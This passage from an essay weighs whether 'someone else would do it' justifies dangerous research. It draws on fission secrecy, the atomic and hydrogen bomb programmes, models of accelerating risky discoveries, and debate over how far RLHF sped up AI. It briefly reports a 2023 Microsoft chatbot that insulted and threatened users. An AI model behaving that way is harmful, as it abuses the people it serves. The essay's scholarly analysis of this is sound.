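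Several things had changed since Joliot's refusal. France was falling to the German army, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier. The request now came from a committee of the leading scientific body in the United States. It also went to a handful of editors, so nobody had to trust dozens of laboratories to keep quiet.

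The promise about credit was also kept. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters that Tate exchanged in 1946 about 18 withheld papers. Two of them, which Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had sent in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium, and McMillan was an author of the first. The journal printed both in April 1946. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the five-year delay did not deprive them of the recognition that Joliot's team had feared losing.

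Other people reached some of the withheld ideas on their own. Smyth mentions a December 1940 letter in which Cockcroft suggested that physicists investigate plutonium. This was seven months after Turner wrote to Szilard, though the Berkeley paper may have given Cockcroft a clue. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, the Soviet physicist Maslov (1941) urged his government to start work on the military use of atomic energy. He said the evidence for a chain reaction came mostly from research published abroad, and by then enough of it was in print to make his case.

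### The carbon measurement

The most dramatic claim for withholding concerns a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so a reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Carbon, in the form of graphite, was cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that it absorbed very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Pegram then asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi complied.

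Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed a lot of neutrons. According to Weart, they gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they needed as heavy water and never got enough of. He thinks that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If he is right, withholding it may have mattered even though a rival did the same work within months, as the replaceability argument would predict, because the rival made an error that Fermi's value could have corrected.

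Historians have disputed how much the error mattered. Mark Walker, who has studied the German project in detail, argues that German Army officials learned that impurities had spoiled the measurement, because traces of elements such as boron absorb neutrons. They rejected graphite, he argues, because they judged that purifying enough of it would cost more than producing heavy water. If he is right, they would have learned little new from the American number, though they might have decided because of it that pure graphite was worth the money.

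Other countries' choices give some support to both readings. The French chose deuterium, the British followed them, and Soviet scientists at first did not take carbon seriously, so a country could pass over graphite without making the German error. But all three also lacked Fermi's value, and Weart thinks it could have led them to choose differently too. Withholding the number probably slowed Germany's rivals as well as Germany, though its effect on Germany remains uncertain. The next section, on the wartime bomb projects, covers what Germany could have built with a working reactor.

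### Flerov and the missing articles

The young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, with Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron striking it. The *Physical Review* published their finding in 1940. J. F. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, says that it passed without comment, and attributes this to American caution about drawing attention to the subject. Other explanations are possible, since most short papers receive little comment in print.

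In 1942 Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign scientific journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He inferred that Western scientists were building a nuclear weapon and had classified their work, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to resume Soviet research and build a bomb. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence reports had confirmed the Western work.

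The withheld papers could have shown Soviet physicists how to build a reactor, and when they did not appear, Flerov concluded that somebody thought they were worth hiding. His letter was one of several things pushing Stalin towards a bomb. Maslov had proposed military work the year before, and Soviet spies were supplying better evidence than the missing papers. Without Flerov's letter, the Soviet government would probably have learned much the same thing from Maslov and the spies.

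The censorship Flerov had noticed was publicly known. TIME reported that American scientific publications were being voluntarily censored, and that the *Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. Breit's committee was only partly responsible. According to Smyth, most American physicists had gone into war work of one kind or another, and eventually almost no papers were reaching the committee. Even if it had approved every paper it received, Flerov would have seen thinner journals with very few of the familiar names.

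## The German bomb programme and the hydrogen bomb

The physicists who kept fission papers out of print in 1940 feared Germany in particular, and many of them went on to build an atomic bomb because they believed Germany was building one. A few years after the war, the United States set out to build a hydrogen bomb because the Soviet Union might do so first. In both cases people feared a specific rival, and historians have since learned enough about that rival's work to judge how accurate the fear was.

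### The fear of a German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had stayed in Germany. That year the Norwegian company that made heavy water warned the French government that German firms were trying to buy its entire supply, as the historian Rebecca Erbelding explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *World War II*. By July 1941 a committee of British physicists had concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that one might be ready in two or three years. They had to consider that German physicists might have reached the same conclusion.

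The Germans do not seem to have got that far. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what money and resources a bomb would need. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious, and Germany in effect chose not to build one. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people.

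Historians disagree about Heisenberg's part in this. Thomas Powers argues that he knew how little uranium a bomb needs and kept it to himself, while others think he never worked it out. Holloway also describes a middle position, that Heisenberg never tried to calculate what a bomb would take because he was not eager for one. If Powers is right, the Allies misjudged what their rivals would do, though they were right about what those rivals could do.

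The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, also took shape in 1942, so it did nearly all its work after Germany had dropped out. Starting it may still have been right, because even a modest chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was a strong reason to begin, and nobody on the Allied side could rule that out in 1942. But this kind of reason holds only while the uncertainty lasts.

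General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how close the Germans were to a bomb. In November 1944 its scientists reached Strasbourg, where they read the papers of physicists who had worked on the German project and concluded that no German bomb was near. Germany had not even built a working reactor. The Americans had done that two years earlier, as the philosopher of science Heather Douglas points out in *The Bitter Aftertaste of “Technical Sweetness”*.

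### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, saw in 1939 that fission might make a bomb, and at first he tried to put it out of his mind. "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice," he wrote in a 1985 article, in a passage that The Independent quotes, adding that it did not occur to him to do it himself. He changed his mind, reasoning that the only way to stop Germany using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. Miller (2005) reprints that part of the article in *Leaving Manhatten Project*.

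The chemist who takes the nerve-agent job says her work makes no difference because someone else would do it, whereas Rotblat thought his could make a great difference because someone else was already doing it. He wanted an Allied bomb to deter Germany from using its own, so a German bomb would not have been a substitute for the Allied one. Both arguments fail if nobody else would do the work.

Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the house where he was living and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He also inferred that the Germans were unlikely to get the bomb first, since the Americans were taking so long, and anyone at Los Alamos could have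 worked this out without help from spies. He explains in an extract in *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life, that he stayed for some months because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on the bomb long before. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Miller calls Rotblat the only physicist who left the project on ethical grounds. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would prove correct, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists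 had no such scruples and were content to let others decide how their work was used. He was describing people he had disagreed with, and relied partly on much later conversations, so his account of how common each reason was is only rough. But none of the reasons he lists involves a rival bomb programme.

The security staff at Los Alamos had a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that it was full of fabrications, but they still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Step 4 of the replaceability argument, that refusing changes nothing else, may therefore have been true of Rotblat, but only because his employer kept his reasons secret.

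Work at the laboratory sped up after Germany surrendered. Oppenheimer, its director, later recalled that the scientists never worked harder than in the summer of 1945. Douglas says that many of them now justified the work differently, arguing that people would give up war only if they saw what the bomb did in this one.

Oppenheimer gave a simpler account in 1954, at a government hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. There he made the remark about technical sweetness that Hinton used to paraphrase. He added that you argue about what to do with an invention only after you have had your technical success, and that it had been that way with the atomic bomb. This fits the curiosity that Rotblat heard about most often. It also explains why the news from Germany changed so little, since a problem's technical appeal doesn't depend on whether anyone else is working on it.

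### The first Soviet bomb

Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival, but in early 1945 its project was about as small as Germany's, according to Holloway. Stalin had approved a modest research effort in September 1942. In May 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, were asking for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff.

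Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Kurchatov, according to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without American help, though more slowly, and that Stalin would have wanted one whatever the Americans told him. So the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb anyway, but the American bomb greatly affected when it did.

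Spies also helped the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test. He also told them how often plutonium nuclei split spontaneously, which they could not measure because they had no plutonium. But spying could not supply uranium, and in 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough of it. According to Kurchatov, a hundred tons of uranium oxide that they found hidden in Germany saved them about a year on their first reactor. A later reactor, built to make plutonium, had to shut down for a year. Kurchatov had aimed for a bomb in 1947 and tested one in August 1949. Because fuel was so scarce, the stolen design may have saved less time than its quality suggests.

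### The committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as deuterium, and uses an atomic bomb to start it. Edward Teller had been working on the idea, known as the Super, since 1942. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the weapon was possible, they could not prevent it, only delay it by some years. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 gave him and his allies a chance to win government support for a crash programme. They argued that the Soviet Union would eventually build the weapon, and that if the United States held back, it would be choosing to become a second-class power.

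The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, which reported on 30 October (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The committee thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but advised against making that effort. It also favoured producing more fissile material and more battlefield atomic weapons, and working on boosting, which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. Its objection was to a weapon with no upper limit on its power, which the majority feared might become "a weapon of genocide".

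The majority wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop the Super. They thought it was uncertain that the Russians would succeed within a decade, but their case did not depend on this. They wrote that building the Super would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians used theirs, America's stock of atomic bombs would be just as effective in reply. Their advice would therefore have been the same if they had known that a rival was at work.

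Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the physicist who in 1939 had pressed Fermi to take the dangers of fission seriously, wrote a separate opinion. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in pledging not to develop one. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect a rival's progress towards a test. It had detected the Soviet atomic test weeks earlier.

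President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme. An official at the January meeting recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, his advisers said yes, and Truman replied that in that case there was no choice.

Calculations in 1950 showed that the design the advisers had considered in 1949 was useless, because it needed far too much tritium, a rare and costly form of hydrogen, and the fusion would probably die out. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. Oppenheimer was referring to this design when he spoke of technical sweetness. He said that one could argue against the tortured programme of 1949, but the 1951 design was so sweet that "you could not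 argue about that". He did not mention any increase in the Soviet threat in that answer.

| Date | Country | Test | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first Teller–Ulam bomb, far too heavy to use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a pure fission bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe-4", partly fusion, a design that could not reach megatons | 0.4 megatons |
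| March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that aircraft could deliver | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, dropped from a bomber at half its design strength | 1.5 megatons |

### Would waiting have cost much?

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asks in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumes that the Soviet Union would still have tested Joe-4 in August 1953 despite American restraint, and that the United States would have detected the test and started a crash programme of its own. The Americans actually took 33 months to get from Truman's announcement to Mike, and the same interval from August 1953 would have ended in the spring of 1956. York thinks it would have been shorter, perhaps ending as early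 as September 1955, because by then the United States would have had better computers, three more years of theory and results from the boosting tests.

It is harder to say when the Soviet Union would have tested a true hydrogen bomb. In what York calls the worst plausible case, it still does so in November 1955, as it did in reality, and the two countries' first tests are within months of each other. In the case he thinks most probable, the Soviet test comes in 1957 or 1958, because without Mike the Russians would not have known that a much better design existed. Either way, he argues, a gap of a few months between first tests would have mattered little, since it takes years to build a stockpile. The United States would also have had King, which was more powerful than Joe-4. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who examines York's argument on his blog Restricted Data, adds that in 1955 the United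 States had 3,057 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 200.

The weak point, as Wellerstein notes, is York's assumption that Teller and Ulam's idea would have come on schedule whenever the crash programme began. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that the idea came from a series of accidents. If so, a programme that started in 1953 might have missed it for years. But the Soviet Union could not have counted on such accidents either, so Bethe's view makes York's dates less certain without clearly favouring either country.

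Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from building it. They would have seen American restraint as a trick, or as stupidity or weakness, and would have taken advantage of it. Sakharov was a young physicist at the time and took no part in Stalin's decisions, so he was judging from what he knew of the two men's methods. Holloway, working from the documents, also sees no real chance that Stalin would have held back, according to a 2015 review of his book on the blog Restating the Obvious. The reviewer strongly disagrees with him.

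York had already assumed that Stalin would go ahead, so Sakharov's recollection does not refute him, though people sometimes use it that way. York gave much less than an even chance to a more hopeful possibility, that Eisenhower and Khrushchev might have agreed to do without the new design if nobody had found it until they were in power. The recollection does count against that possibility, but the evidence is limited because it concerns Stalin, who died in March 1953, before either country had a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could drop.

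### How far American work sped up the Soviet one

Soviet records opened since York wrote show that Moscow was working on the hydrogen bomb well before Truman's decision. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, used Russian presidential archives to date the order for this work to June 1948. But the order was a reaction to American work. In March that year Fuchs had handed over a detailed description of Teller's early design, and Soviet leaders took it as a sign that the Americans were making major advances. After a planning conference in June 1949, Beria made no new administrative decisions about the hydrogen bomb until the day of Truman's announcement. That may have been partly because the atomic bomb took priority, but it still suggests that Washington influenced the pace of Soviet work.

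The stolen secrets were less useful than the alarm they caused. Teller's early design did not work, and Soviet physicists worked on their version, the Tube, until early 1954. Sakharov devised a different design, the Layer Cake, which became the bomb the Americans called Joe-4. Spies did supply useful data on how readily deuterium and tritium fuse, which made the Layer Cake look far more promising. Officials sent the data to the physicists on 27 April 1949, but the *Physical Review* had already published similar data in its issue of 15 April.

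It is less clear what the Soviet Union learned from the American tests. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argue that fallout from Mike could have revealed the essential secret, that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe told them the Russians would have needed about three years to use this information. Hirsch and Mathews also found that British scientists learned the key to their own bomb from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. But Holloway, persuaded by Goncharov's archival work, concludes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. They found the compression idea themselves in the first months of 1954. Sakharov had mentioned a similar idea in a January 1949 report but did not pursue it for five years.

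If Holloway is right, York's prediction of a delay until 1957 or 1958 loses the support it drew from fallout. The rest of its support remains, because Holloway agrees that Truman's decision, Mike and Bravo each made the Soviet effort more urgent. Without an American programme to copy or fear, the Soviet Union would probably still have built a hydrogen bomb, perhaps a few years later.

### What the people who feared a rival knew

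The claim that a rival would build the bomb was false for Germany after 1942 and probably true for the Soviet Union in 1950, but in both cases people acted on it before they had good evidence. Truman's advisers were right that the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, but they did not know whether the Russians were trying. According to Holloway, the United States had no information about the Soviet programme until the test of August 1953. Some advocates of building the bomb argued that the Soviet Union might well be ahead, but it was not. According to von Hippel (2017), Sakharov justified his own work on the Soviet bomb by the danger of an American monopoly.

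McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books that no American or Soviet representative ever raised with the other side whether there was an alternative. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have been one way to raise the question. Stalin would very likely have refused it, or signed it and cheated. By York's estimate, the Americans could have waited for his answer, and even for the first sign of cheating, and still have had a hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union.

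## How much it matters to bring an inevitable discovery forward

York could treat a gap of a few months between two countries' hydrogen bombs as unimportant because neither country could build a stockpile in that time. For other discoveries, a few months may matter a great deal. Suppose somebody will certainly make a discovery, but without one particular contributor it would come later by a delay D, which might be sixteen days or four years. People who use the replaceability argument usually treat a small D as zero. How much D matters depends on what would have happened during that time.

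### What changes when it comes sooner

Bringing a discovery forward makes both its benefits and its harms start earlier. If a drug saves 100,000 people a year and arrives six months sooner, it saves about 50,000 more people, which is the yearly number multiplied by D, the number of years by which the discovery is brought forward. A poison that kills 1,000 people a year and arrives six months sooner kills about 500 more. These figures assume that the yearly numbers are steady and that whatever replaces the drug or the poison still arrives on its old date.

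Bringing a dangerous discovery forward also gives people less time to write rules, train inspectors and learn how to control the technology before it arrives. If that work makes a disaster less likely, losing the time does harm, but how much depends on how people would have used it. In the idle months that Szilard complained of in 1939 and 1940, for example, people did little to prepare.

Bringing one discovery forward may change the order in which discoveries are made. A nerve agent discovered six months before its antidote is more dangerous than one discovered six months after it.

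Making a discovery earlier may not bring the later steps forward at all. A shortage of uranium, for example, held back the Soviet bomb even after spies had supplied a design. A bottleneck can also delay a discovery's benefits without delaying its harms. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that many medical innovations must pass long clinical trials and then need more time to reach patients around the world. A discovery that arrives ten weeks early may therefore help nobody any sooner, while someone who wants to misuse it doesn't have to wait for trials.

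### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a technology might kill all 8 billion people when it arrives, and each year of preparation lowers the chance of that by one percentage point. A contributor brings it forward by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.2 points higher, which comes to 16 million expected deaths. This is an average over a 499 in 500 chance that the lost ten weeks change nothing and a 1 in 500 chance that they lead to everyone's death. The technology also saves 10 million lives a year once it works, so arriving early saves 2 million. The net effect of the contributor's work is 14 million more expected deaths.

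Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the answer.

| What changes | Expected deaths from less preparation | Expected lives saved by arriving early | Arriving early is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 million | 2 million | worse |
| Preparation lowers the risk by only 0.1 points a year | 1.6 million | 2 million | slightly better |
| The worst case kills 8 million people | 16,000 | 2 million | much better |
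| The technology prevents all deaths, about 62 million a year | 16 million | 12.4 million | worse |
| It also ends another danger that has a 1-point chance each year of killing everyone | 16 million | 18 million | slightly better |
| Clinical trials hold up the benefits for the whole ten weeks | 16 million | 0 | worse |

The 62 million is a real figure, since Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day.

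The harms and benefits are both proportional to D, at least for short delays, so D doesn't affect which is larger. With the original numbers, arriving early is worse whenever a year of preparation lowers the risk by more than 10 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.125 percentage points, whether D is ten weeks or an afternoon. A shorter delay reduces the harm but can't turn it into a benefit, and the harm may still be large. At these invented rates, bringing the technology forward by Hinton's "week or two" would cause an expected loss of 1.3 to 2.7 million lives.

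The answer therefore depends mostly on how fast preparation lowers the risk, which nobody has measured for any technology that might kill everyone. It also depends on whether we count future people, since including 72 billion people not yet born would lower the threshold tenfold, to 0.0125 percentage points a year.

### Speeding up all progress at once

The example changes when one technology arrives and leaves the rest of the world the same. Philosophers and economists have more often asked what happens if all progress speeds up. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* considers this question. On his view, delay is bad because some people who could have lived never do, but extinction is worse because none of them do. If humanity could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. As Bostrom now summarises the paper,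 even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

In *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord finds that the case for speeding up progress depends on what ends humanity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a burst of progress permanently puts everything a year ahead, and that a year of human life is worth 1 today and will be worth 10 by the end. If an asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date, people skip one of today's years and gain an extra year at the end, for a net gain of 9. But if humanity dies of something it invents, the end also comes a year sooner, so people skip one of today's years and gain nothing, for a loss of 1. Ord thinks we know so little about which is true that the standard argument for advancing progress is in doubt.

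Giving less weight to losses in the far future can rescue the argument. *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies* quotes Ord's reply that progress would then be good only because society is impatient, and that the rationale would be "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2024) argue that faster development usually lowers the total risk. If a risky technology already exists, a society that stops developing stays exposed to it. Faster development shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 0.1 per cent risk each year, getting through it in 50 years instead of 100 cuts the total from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. A richer society is also willing to give up more consumption for safety, so faster growth leads it to spend heavily on protection sooner. In the latest version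 of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

In a discussion of an early version of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that a lack of wealth may not be what holds safety back. He argued that countries will spend money on dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. The hydrogen bomb supports his argument, since the United States built it for that reason when it was the richest country in the world.

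Even if Aschenbrenner and Trammell are right, their result does little to justify bringing forward a single dangerous discovery. They limit it to "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which no field speeds up more than the others. A chemist who finishes a nerve agent four years early speeds up nerve agents but not antidotes, detectors or treaties.

Moving faster also does not reduce a risk that people run only once, when a technology arrives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such a risk against the background risk that builds up while people wait. If waiting cuts the one-off risk by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity, it is best to wait until the one-off risk is down to about 1 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

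*Book Review* also relays Trammell's argument that people who believe growth is more or less inevitable might as well speed it up, if growth either always raises or always lowers the risk and nobody knows which. The idea seems to be that if growth always makes the world more dangerous, catastrophe will come eventually whatever anyone does. But the people who would be alive in the meantime have good reason to want it delayed.

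### A weapon before its defence

Because the case for speeding up progress in general is so uncertain, Ord suggests speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others. Jonas Sandbrink and his co-authors propose a similar principle, which they call differential technology development. They recommend delaying technologies that raise risk and advancing those that lower it, such as defences, safety measures and less dangerous substitutes.

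Suppose a weapon will arrive in five years and the defence against it in six, leaving people exposed for a year. Bringing the weapon forward by ten weeks adds ten weeks of exposure, while bringing the defence forward by ten weeks removes ten. If both arrive ten weeks early, the exposure starts sooner but lasts just as long. So a scientist can agree that both technologies are inevitable and still care a great deal about which one she works on.

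The rate model makes the choice look even more important. Suppose a group working alone needs four years on average. If one of ten weapons groups stops work, the weapon is delayed by about 16 days. If that group then joins a single group working on the defence, the average wait for the defence falls from four years to two. A weapons scientist may therefore be almost perfectly replaceable in her own field and still make a large difference by leaving it. This exaggerates the gain, because she will probably be less good at her new work for a while. But it shows that she can be right that others would replace her and still overlook the main harm of staying, which is slower progress on the defence.

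Sometimes a defence cannot be developed before the threat exists. A chemist may need a nerve agent to test her antidote on, so bringing the agent forward also brings the antidote forward, and the gap between them may stay about the same. Scientists who make dangerous things in order to study defences therefore need to show that the defensive work depends on having the dangerous thing and starts once it exists.

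### How long people alive today should wait

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people now alive. He asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if it might kill them all but might also end ageing. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it and about 1,400 if they survive its arrival, because everyone would then face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

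Few people have to choose between now and never, so he also calculates the best length of time to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, this comes to about eight months. Tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much the answer varies. At the same rate of progress, people should launch at once if the risk is 5 per cent and wait 9.4 years if it is 50 per cent. If they value each later year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, the eight months become 2.6 years.

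The formula's death rate of one in 40 per year is too high for short delays. It implies 200 million deaths in the first year, but the real number is about a third of that because most people alive are not old. For a delay of weeks or months, the real number is the relevant one, and using it can change whether waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is 10 per cent, Bostrom's death rate makes waiting worthwhile only if a year of preparation reduces the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points. With the actual death rate, 0.6 points is enough. In the invented example, a year reduces the risk by one point, so waiting is worthwhile with the actual death rate but not with Bostrom's.

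Bostrom thinks some months matter more than others. He expects safety work to progress fastest in the weeks and months just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing briefly before wide use, though he warns that badly run pauses could backfire. If he is right, someone who speeds up the early research does less damage than someone who cuts the final pause short by the same number of weeks. But the early researcher can't count on the pause, because someone else will decide whether it happens.

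In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper for counting only people alive today and mostly only their own well-being. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

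A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected similarly that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another replied that most people do put the living first. Birth rates are falling, and in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people asked the plainest version of the question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom answered that he would not argue that the view he had analysed was correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. Giving any weight to future people would usually lengthen the delays he found optimal, because extinction would then be a greater loss. But *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that if AI systems that replaced humanity had lives of moral value, a strict utilitarian, who counts all well-being equally, would consider human extinction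 a much smaller loss than the usual argument for delay assumes.

### Christiano's few days

Researchers rarely give a figure for how far they brought something forward, but Paul Christiano has. From 2017 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. He saw it as a first step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Critics said that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous AI closer.

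In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) makes what he calls a wild guess that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. They are so low partly because he thinks others would increasingly have had their own reasons to develop RLHF as AI improved, and partly because imitation, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, worked nearly as well.

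At the invented rates used earlier, losing four days of preparation would add about 770,000 expected deaths, so a few days matter little only if the risk falls slowly with preparation. Christiano would reply that those particular days mattered little. He wrote that hardly any work to reduce the risk was going on each week in 2018, so waking the public up to AI a week earlier did no major harm.

Whether he is right depends on what drives safety work. If it grows as AI advances, reaching every stage four days sooner loses four days of work at the 2018 level, when few people were working on the problem. If it grows over time regardless of AI progress, because students graduate and parliaments pass laws at their own pace, the lost days are the last four before the dangerous system arrives, when thousands of people may be working on safety. Christiano leans towards the first view because he expects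 most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. He also argues that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up in a rush. He thinks such effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT had an effect like ten billion dollars of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of that effect. He also doubted that others would have done the work, since the only other laboratory focused on AI capabilities that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and few people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought people would have noticed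 by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Christiano and Habryka nearly agreed about how much ChatGPT had increased investment. Christiano accepted that it might have raised total investment by 2 to 5 per cent, and estimated that not releasing it would have slowed AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards building AI as capable as people. Attributing half of that delay to RLHF still gives about ten times Christiano's estimate of a few days. Since the guesses of two well-informed people who had followed these events closely differ this much, an outsider's estimate of D for any recent piece of research is unlikely to be accurate to within a factor of ten.

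Habryka soon thought he had better evidence that the next best method was much worse than RLHF. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that insulted and threatened its users, and it had apparently learned from example conversations without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained the chatbot badly. If Habryka was right, step 3 of the replaceability argument fails, because the replacement would have done less to speed up AI.

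Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." His case for the work depends on timing, because he says it let researchers start on harder safety problems earlier. But if he brought RLHF forward by only a short time, which would limit any harm, he also brought work on those problems forward by only a short time. Another commenter, whose own safety methods were meant to build on RLHF, said those methods hadn't worked well on the models of the day, so researchers could have waited until others developed RLHF.

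Both men suspected that D left out the more important effect. Christiano thought the number of people entering the field probably mattered more than the date, and Habryka mainly worried that Google and Microsoft would now race each other. In the rate model, every new group shortens the delay that any one group could cause by dropping out. If ChatGPT drew in new competitors, it made the replacement claim more accurate for everyone who came afterwards.

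## "Better me than someone worse"

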